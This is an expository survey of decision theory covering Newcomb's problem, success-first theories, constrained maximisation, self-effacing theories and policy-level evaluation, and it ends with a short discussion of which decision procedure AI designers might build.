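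Zhao claims that if a series of independent decisions is long enough, and no few of them dwarf the rest, everyone except the extraordinarily risk-averse would prefer always taking the option with the higher expected value. The decisions need not be identical. To apply this to a single decision, Zhao appeals to resolute choice over a lifetime and to a form of rule consequentialism that allows for uncertain outcomes. Zhao concedes that the appeal to a lifetime doesn't cover someone near the end of life with few decisions left.

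A familiar objection to the appeal to a universal rule is that an official may have no influence over the others, and may prefer to play safe whatever they do. Zhao replies that such an official would be making an exception of herself to a rule that she wants everyone to follow, and so would fail to treat other agents as equals. But the official may accept that the others have equally good reason to play safe. Her view then meets the requirement of universal applicability, and she claims no special status. Zhao's reply also depends on a moral ideal of equality, so it gives no reason to an agent who asks only how to achieve her own goals. Wilkinson's argument does give such an agent a reason, if she accepts EDT and wants as many people as possible to be saved.

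### When pooling fails

Pooling requires independent risks. If all 370,000 agents bet on a single spin, there is still a 97.3% chance that they save nobody, and otherwise they save 14.8 million people. If they share 37 wheels, with 10,000 agents to each, there is a 36% chance that nobody is saved. Wilkinson responds that the argument still works with some dependence, provided that outcomes are less closely linked the further apart the agents are. That is plausible for agents scattered across the universe, but less so for doctors who all try the same untested drug, because it may work for all of their patients or for none.

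The group also has to be large relative to the odds against success. Suppose each agent can save one person for certain or take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 1.1 billion. The gamble has the higher expected value, at 1.1 lives. But if all 370,000 agents take it, they have a 99.96% chance of saving nobody. With squared probabilities, gambling becomes the better policy only when the group has nearly 40 billion agents. An agent who includes that many in her reference class needs good evidence that they exist and that their choices vary with hers.

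Finally, the agents have to care about the total. A rescuer who wants above all to save someone herself will fail 97.3% of the time, however many others spin and succeed. Asking what everyone should do makes no difference to her, because her own odds stay the same when everyone follows the same policy. Wilkinson therefore limits his conclusion to moral decisions. If the prizes were money for the agents themselves, they could agree in advance to share their winnings. Each of 370,000 gamblers would then receive close to 1.08 units instead of 40 or nothing, but without the agreement most would receive nothing.

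## Whether a decision theory must recommend itself

Arguments for evaluating policies often appeal to results. One-boxers usually leave with more money than two-boxers, hitchhikers who would pay the driver get out of the desert, and a large group of rescuers saves more people if they all spin. Such results can show that a way of deciding is the best one for everyone to have. To conclude that an agent should act on it now, we also need the premise that acts are rational if they come from the best way of deciding to have. Many critics of policy-level theories accept the results but reject this premise.

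### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers sometimes taunt two-boxers by asking why they aren't rich if they are so smart. Arif Ahmed and Huw Price stated the argument more carefully in 2012. One-boxing brings more money on average than two-boxing, and everyone can see this in advance, so CDT recommends the option that foreseeably does worse.

Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), replied that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. Their opaque boxes were already empty, so they got the most they could, which was $1,000. He said the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, because the predictor puts the money in place before anyone chooses and the irrational choice does not cause it to be there.

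On this view, the argument compares people who had different opportunities. Someone who takes $1,000,000 when they could have had $1,001,000 ends up far richer than someone who takes $1,000 when the only alternative was $0, but only the second chose well. *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a dialogue in which Chloe, a two-boxer, complains that the comparison is unfair because Erica, a one-boxer, had more money in front of her.

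James Joyce gave a similar reply using a version with a bank account. On Friday, a psychologist pays $1,000,000 into the agent's account if he expects her to refuse the $1,000 he will offer her on Monday. Joyce's two-boxer admits she wishes she had been the sort of person he expected to refuse. But she knows she isn't, so she expects the account to be empty and takes the $1,000. She can wish for a different disposition and still think she made the right choice.

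Lewis wanted to show that even one-boxers must admit that a predictor could make rational people poor, whatever rationality turns out to be. He found that they don't have to. Suppose a reliable predictor announces that he will leave the million only for people he expects to make the choice that EDT condemns:

- If EDT condemns one-boxing, then one-boxing is a sign that the million is there, so EDT recommends it.
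- If EDT condemns two-boxing, then two-boxing is a sign that the million is there, so EDT recommends it.
- If EDT condemns neither, the predictor never leaves the million, so EDT condemns one-boxing because it gives up $1,000 for nothing.

Each possibility contradicts itself, so the predictor cannot do what he announces. An evidential decision theorist can consistently deny that irrational choices ever foreseeably make people richer than rational ones, and a causal decision theorist can consistently say that they sometimes do. Lewis called this a standoff. Adam Bales also argues, in *Richness and rationality* (2018), that the argument does not settle the dispute over CDT.

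Lewis's result concerns what an agent expects when she chooses. In the transparent Newcomb problem, she already knows what the boxes contain, so people who follow EDT take both boxes, as people who follow CDT do. Both groups tend to end up poor, and someone who leaves the $1,000 could direct the same taunt at either.

### Treating decision theories as the variable

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, tries to turn the taunt into a general method. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist who develops medicines and then tests how well they work. The decision theorist's tests are thought experiments that measure how well people achieve their goals, whatever those are. A theory is "success-first" if its supporters justify it by its results in such tests instead of deriving it from intuitive axioms.

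Greene traces this approach to the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people to name heads or tails and imagine winning a prize if a partner in another room named the same side. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either side, and players who choose at random match half the time. But a large majority choose heads, and if 80% do, they match 68% of the time. Schelling concluded that the best available rule for such a game is rational, however people justify it.

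An experimenter has to decide what to vary. In Newcomb's problem, she has two options:

- She can vary the act and hold fixed everything it doesn't cause, including the prediction. Two-boxing then brings $1,000 more.
- She can vary the decision theory a person uses and let the prediction respond. People whose theory recommends one-boxing then tend to get $1,000,000, and people whose theory recommends two-boxing tend to get $1,000.

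Both experiments measure causal effects. Greene therefore thinks a one-boxer can keep the causal notion of expected utility, and that the real dispute is whether rationality depends on the effects of acts or the effects of decision theories. He supports the second view by arguing that it would be odd if rationality were a handicap, like poor eyesight or bad luck.

Decision problems usually describe what an agent believes, which is not enough to run an experiment, even an imagined one. Nozick said only that the agent had enormous confidence in the predictor, and it doesn't follow from her confidence that one-boxers get rich. Greene's solution has three steps:

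1. Describe the agent's beliefs in as much detail as the problem requires.
2. Imagine a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, so that if she is 99% confident in the predictor, the predictor is right 99% of the time.
3. Work out the average result for people who use each theory in that situation.

Greene idealises the people in the experiment by giving them accurate beliefs and unlimited ability to calculate. His reason is that a flu medicine hasn't failed if the person it didn't help only thought he had flu. Without these idealisations, an experimenter could still ask which theory works best for people with limited time, but a different theory might win.

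Greene also excludes situations that reward or punish people simply for using a particular theory. If a demon killed everyone who followed CDT, that would not count against CDT, just as poisoning the patients who take a medicine would not show that the medicine is ineffective. This exclusion does not cover Newcomb's problem, because the predictor fills the box for anyone she expects to one-box, including a causal decision theorist she expects to do so by mistake. Greene therefore rejects the claim that she rewards people *for* irrationality.

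The method agrees with FDT that people should smoke in the smoking lesion problem, and that the traveller in Death in Damascus should choose the more pleasant city, or buy the unpredictable coin if someone offers it.

Greene's main experiment is causal, so it starts when a person can adopt a theory. If the predictor made her prediction before the agent was born, the agent's theory cannot have influenced it. Greene says that an experiment in which the prediction varied anyway would test whatever produces agents, not the theories they use. Even with such an early prediction, FDT recommends one-boxing if the predictor modelled the agent's procedure. So Greene's measure of success doesn't fully support FDT, though he suggests that FDT might solve a problem for earlier theories.

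The problem is when to evaluate a plan. By causal standards, one-boxing is the better plan before the prediction is made, and two-boxing is better afterwards. In his doctoral dissertation, *Rationality and Success* (Greene 2013), Greene recommended acting on the plan that would have been best "at the beginning". In 2018 he pointed out that it is hard to locate such a beginning in a causal version of Meacham's cohesive theory, because an agent who sets aside all her evidence doesn't know whether the prediction has happened yet. If the predictor is nearly perfect, she should plan to one-box only if she thinks there is more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that the prediction hasn't happened. Greene doubts that she could assign any definite probability to this.

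The dissertation also predicts that, given enough time and varied enough surroundings, people will tend to adopt ways of deciding that reliably bring success. Like the evolutionary argument for *Homo moralis*, this would explain why a disposition spreads without showing that each act it produces is rational.

### Constrained maximisation

David Gauthier had already tried to justify acts by the dispositions behind them in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared straightforward maximisers, who always choose the act with the highest expected utility, with constrained maximisers, who cooperate with people disposed to cooperate but defect against everyone else. He held that a disposition is rational if an agent can expect to do at least as well with it as with any other.

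Sobel's *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* recounts two opposing arguments from Gauthier. The first favours straightforward maximisation, because its followers can take advantage of cooperators and lose nothing against defectors. Gauthier rejected it because it treats other people's behaviour as independent of one's disposition. If everyone can see everyone else's disposition, constrained maximisers get $5 each from one another in Aomame's dilemma, while a straightforward maximiser gets $1 from everyone and never has a cooperator to exploit.

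Real people can't see one another's dispositions so clearly. Suppose each constrained maximiser judges other people's type correctly with probability *a*, independently of what the other person decides, and cooperates only with people she takes to be constrained maximisers. The average payoffs in dollars are:

| | Meeting a constrained maximiser | Meeting a straightforward maximiser |
|---|---|---|
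| Constrained maximiser | 1 + 8*a* − 4*a*² | *a* |
| Straightforward maximiser | 10 − 9*a* | 1 |

If half the population is constrained and people meet at random, 60% accuracy isn't enough. Constrained maximisers then average $2.48 and straightforward maximisers $2.80. With 90% accuracy, the averages are $2.93 and $1.45. The accuracy at which constrained maximisation starts to pay depends on how common it already is:

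| Share of constrained maximisers | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 96% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 50% | 65% |
| Nearly everyone | 62% |

These calculations allow for two constrained maximisers misjudging each other, so that one cooperates while the other defects. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, extended Gauthier's argument to include these mistakes but still found it defective. Franssen suggested that the argument might apply only to a single person joining people who simply follow rules. If the others are also choosing their dispositions, the newcomer can't treat the share of constrained maximisers as fixed. When nobody else is constrained, being constrained gets her *a* dollars instead of $1, so universal defection is stable. When many people are constrained, someone who can imitate them without sharing their disposition does even better than they do.

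Even if the calculation succeeds, it doesn't show that the act of cooperating is rational. If Aomame has become a constrained maximiser, and a partner who recognised this is about to cooperate, she can still get $10 by defecting and only $5 by cooperating. Gauthier needs the further premise that a rational disposition makes the acts that express it rational, which doesn't follow from the payoffs in the table.

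Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, instead interprets the disposition of constrained maximisation as a pragmatic form of team reasoning, in which people ask what they should do together. Gauthier did not apply constrained maximisation to cases like Whiff and Poof's, because the best outcome there is already an equilibrium, but Sugden would apply it to them as well as to the Prisoner's Dilemma. On this reading, Aomame cooperates because that is her part in the best joint plan, and she no longer needs to infer from the benefits of having the disposition that she should cooperate. But this does not yet give someone who asks only what she should do herself a reason to join the team.

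### Theories that advise against following them

Derek Parfit rejected Gauthier's premise in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In an example he took from Schelling, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational. He then begs the robber to go ahead, and the robber, who can see that threats no longer work, has less reason to carry them out. Taking the drug was rational, but that doesn't make the man's actions under its influence rational.

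Parfit called a theory self-effacing if it implies that people should believe some other theory instead. He denied that this shows the theory to be false. In his example, Satan rules the universe and ensures that believing the best theory of rationality has effects that are bad by that theory's own standards. The theory would then imply that everyone should stop believing it, but it would still be the best theory.

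Philosophers often distinguish a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing, from a criterion of rightness, which is a standard for what makes an act right or rational. A utilitarian parent might do more good by acting from affection than by calculating the effects of every hug. She can use affection as her procedure and keep utilitarianism as her criterion. Similarly, a causal decision theorist can keep CDT as her criterion and recommend a habit of one-boxing. MacAskill suspects that defenders of FDT are often asking which procedure is best to have. If so, FDT is not a rival to CDT and EDT, which are criteria for which acts are rational.

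Defenders of policy-level theories have two replies. First, Satan punishes people for believing a particular theory, a kind of case that Greene excludes, whereas the predictor in Newcomb's problem responds only to what people will do. Second, utilitarians usually recommend other procedures because people are slow, biased or easily distrusted, and an ideal utilitarian would need them less. But CDT's trouble with predictors remains even when agents calculate perfectly, and the more reliably an agent follows CDT, the easier it is to predict that she will two-box.

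These replies show that CDT recommends against itself in an unusually wide range of cases, but that does not make it false. The case against it depends on how much we want a theory to recommend itself. In the transparent Newcomb problem, this aim conflicts with MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, because a theory that an agent would be glad to have adopted before the prediction must recommend leaving the $1,000. There may be no theory with every attractive feature, just as no voting system meets every reasonable condition.

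### What a causal decision theorist would turn into

CDT doesn't recommend that an agent adopt FDT in full. Suppose that on 1 January she can choose the rule she will follow from then on, and in March she will face two Newcomb problems. One predictor scanned her brain in December, and the other will scan it in February. Both are 99% accurate.

Her new rule can affect what the second predictor finds, so planning to one-box in that problem is worth $990,000, compared with $11,000 for planning to two-box. The rule can't affect the December scan, so in the first problem two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the scan's result. By CDT's standards, the best rule is to one-box when the prediction comes after 1 January and to two-box when it came before. Some writers call this rule "son of CDT".

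If the December predictor could tell what rule she would adopt, these are the average winnings from the two problems:

| Rule | Scan in December | Scan in February | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-box in both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $22,000 |
| Mixed rule | $11,000 | $990,000 | $1,001,000 |
| One-box in both | $990,000 | $990,000 | $1,980,000 |

The same applies to copies. If somebody is going to copy Aomame tomorrow, she can change her rule today and cause both of her successors to cooperate, so each gets $5 instead of $1. If somebody copied her yesterday, changing her rule won't change her twin's, and CDT tells her to keep defecting against that twin. If she and a friend will come to think alike next summer, that gives her no reason to change now unless her change will cause the friend to cooperate.

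Critics find the mixed rule ugly because it treats equally good predictors differently depending on a date. They add that an agent who has already given up choosing the act with the best effects might as well adopt the simpler rule that earns more. A causal decision theorist can answer that the date isn't arbitrary, since her decision can make a difference only from then on. She has no causal reason to pay $1,000 to match a prediction she can't change. But she must concede that the mixed rule is not CDT. When March comes, CDT will recommend two-boxing in both problems, and she will do better because she no longer follows it.

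### Which predictors, and how many people

Greene judges theories by their average results, which depend on which situations the test includes. He suspects that no theory is best in all the situations he would allow. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* shows how the ranking can change even within Newcomb's problem. In its example, a policy-maker could make everyone in a population use the same theory, for instance through education, and wants the highest average utility.

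Let *x* be the small prize and *z* the large one. Let Δ be the difference between the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing if everyone follows CDT and the probability that she expects it if everyone follows EDT. Assume that people's beliefs about the population are accurate, and that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. CDT then does better on average if

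Δ < *x*/*z*

With the usual prizes, *x*/*z* is 0.001. A predictor can be very accurate and still have a Δ of zero. Suppose she bases her predictions on age, sex and education, which happen to correlate with how people in the existing population choose. If the policy-maker teaches everyone to one-box, their ages and sexes stay the same and so do her predictions (as long as the teaching doesn't count as education). Everyone gets $1,000 less than if they had learned to two-box. But if she uses eye movements or brain activity, the teaching may change what she observes.

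If some predictors respond fully to people's theories and the rest don't respond at all, Δ is the proportion who do. Teaching one-boxing is then better as long as more than one predictor in 1,000 responds. If the large prize were $2,000, more than half would have to respond. A policy-maker therefore needs to know what predictors respond to as well as how often they are right.

Sometimes neither theory is best. Suppose people two-box with probability *p*, and the predictor expects two-boxing with probability *p*². If the transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds $2,000 when the predictor expects one-boxing and nothing otherwise, the average winnings are 1,000*p* + 2,000(1 − *p*²). Always one-boxing brings $2,000 and always two-boxing brings $1,000, but two-boxing a quarter of the time brings $2,125.

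The policy-maker's test is also limited because it treats people as acting independently. When they interact, the best theory for everyone to use may be a bad one for a person to use when no one else does. Some writers in online discussions of decision theory have therefore proposed letting many agents choose theories strategically. Each chooser writes a theory on a slip of paper. Someone then picks a game at random and assigns each player a theory by drawing a slip and putting it back. Each chooser wants the players who use her theory to do well.

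With a single chooser, this is a universalisability test, since every player uses the theory she chooses. In Aomame's dilemma, "always cooperate" and "cooperate only with cooperators" both earn $5, so the test ranks them equally. If a second chooser picks "always defect", players who always cooperate average $2.50, while the defectors average $5.50. If conditional cooperators can recognise defectors perfectly, they average $3 and the defectors get $1. A theory that is good for everyone to follow therefore also has to protect its followers from people who don't follow it.

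The better choice also depends on the number of choosers. Consider a chooser who can pick only "always cooperate" or "always defect" when all the others have picked defection. If she picks cooperation, two players who both draw her slip will still cooperate with each other. With *n* choosers, cooperation earns her players an average of 5/*n* dollars and defection earns them $1, so she does better by picking cooperation if there are fewer than five choosers. She can reach that conclusion by ordinary causal reasoning, because her slip determines what both players do when they both draw it. Like Howard's tournament, the contest can reward cooperation without showing that Aomame should cooperate with a twin whose choice she doesn't control.

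A related proposal uses the example of a market for apps that give advice. One app tells its users to defect in every Prisoner's Dilemma. A rival app gives the same advice, except that it tells both players to cooperate when they both use it. The rival's users do better, so it should win customers. The proposal's general conclusion is that any supposedly optimal procedure that defects against itself could be improved by adding an exception for people who use the improved version.

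People can exploit the app by downloading it, waiting for it to tell their opponent to cooperate, and then defecting. To prevent this, the app has to predict who will follow its advice and offer cooperation only to them, or else take the choice out of its users' hands. The exception also fits poorly with Greene's rules. If players cooperate only with people who use the same named app, they are rewarding a theory as such, and users of a different app that always led to the same acts would miss out on cooperation. To meet Greene's requirement, the app would have to cooperate with anyone who would cooperate in return, and it is much harder to establish who would do so.

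### Whether this matters for building AI systems

Designers of AI systems can choose which decision procedure a system has, so they have a practical reason to ask which is best to have. This has led to disagreement about whether the philosophical dispute matters to them. On one view it matters little. Building a one-boxer would have better effects than building a system that always follows CDT, so even someone who thinks CDT is the correct criterion can refuse to build the latter. She and a defender of FDT would both build systems that leave the $1,000 in the transparent Newcomb problem, and would both design twins to cooperate with each other.

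The opposing view is that good decision-making is the same in a brain and a machine, as arithmetic is the same for a person and a calculator. People who hold this view think the strange advice CDT and EDT give in some cases is a sign that we don't yet understand how decisions work, and that a better understanding would help with AI too. Their main concern is not that somebody will build a system that follows CDT.

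The two camps could still build different systems in some cases. Suppose another company has already finished a system that reasons much as the new one will. A designer who follows CDT can't change how the existing system behaves, so she has no causal reason to make hers cooperate with it in a single encounter that nobody else will learn about. A designer who follows FDT has a reason to do so if she thinks the two systems' choices, or the two designers' choices, depend on the same procedure.
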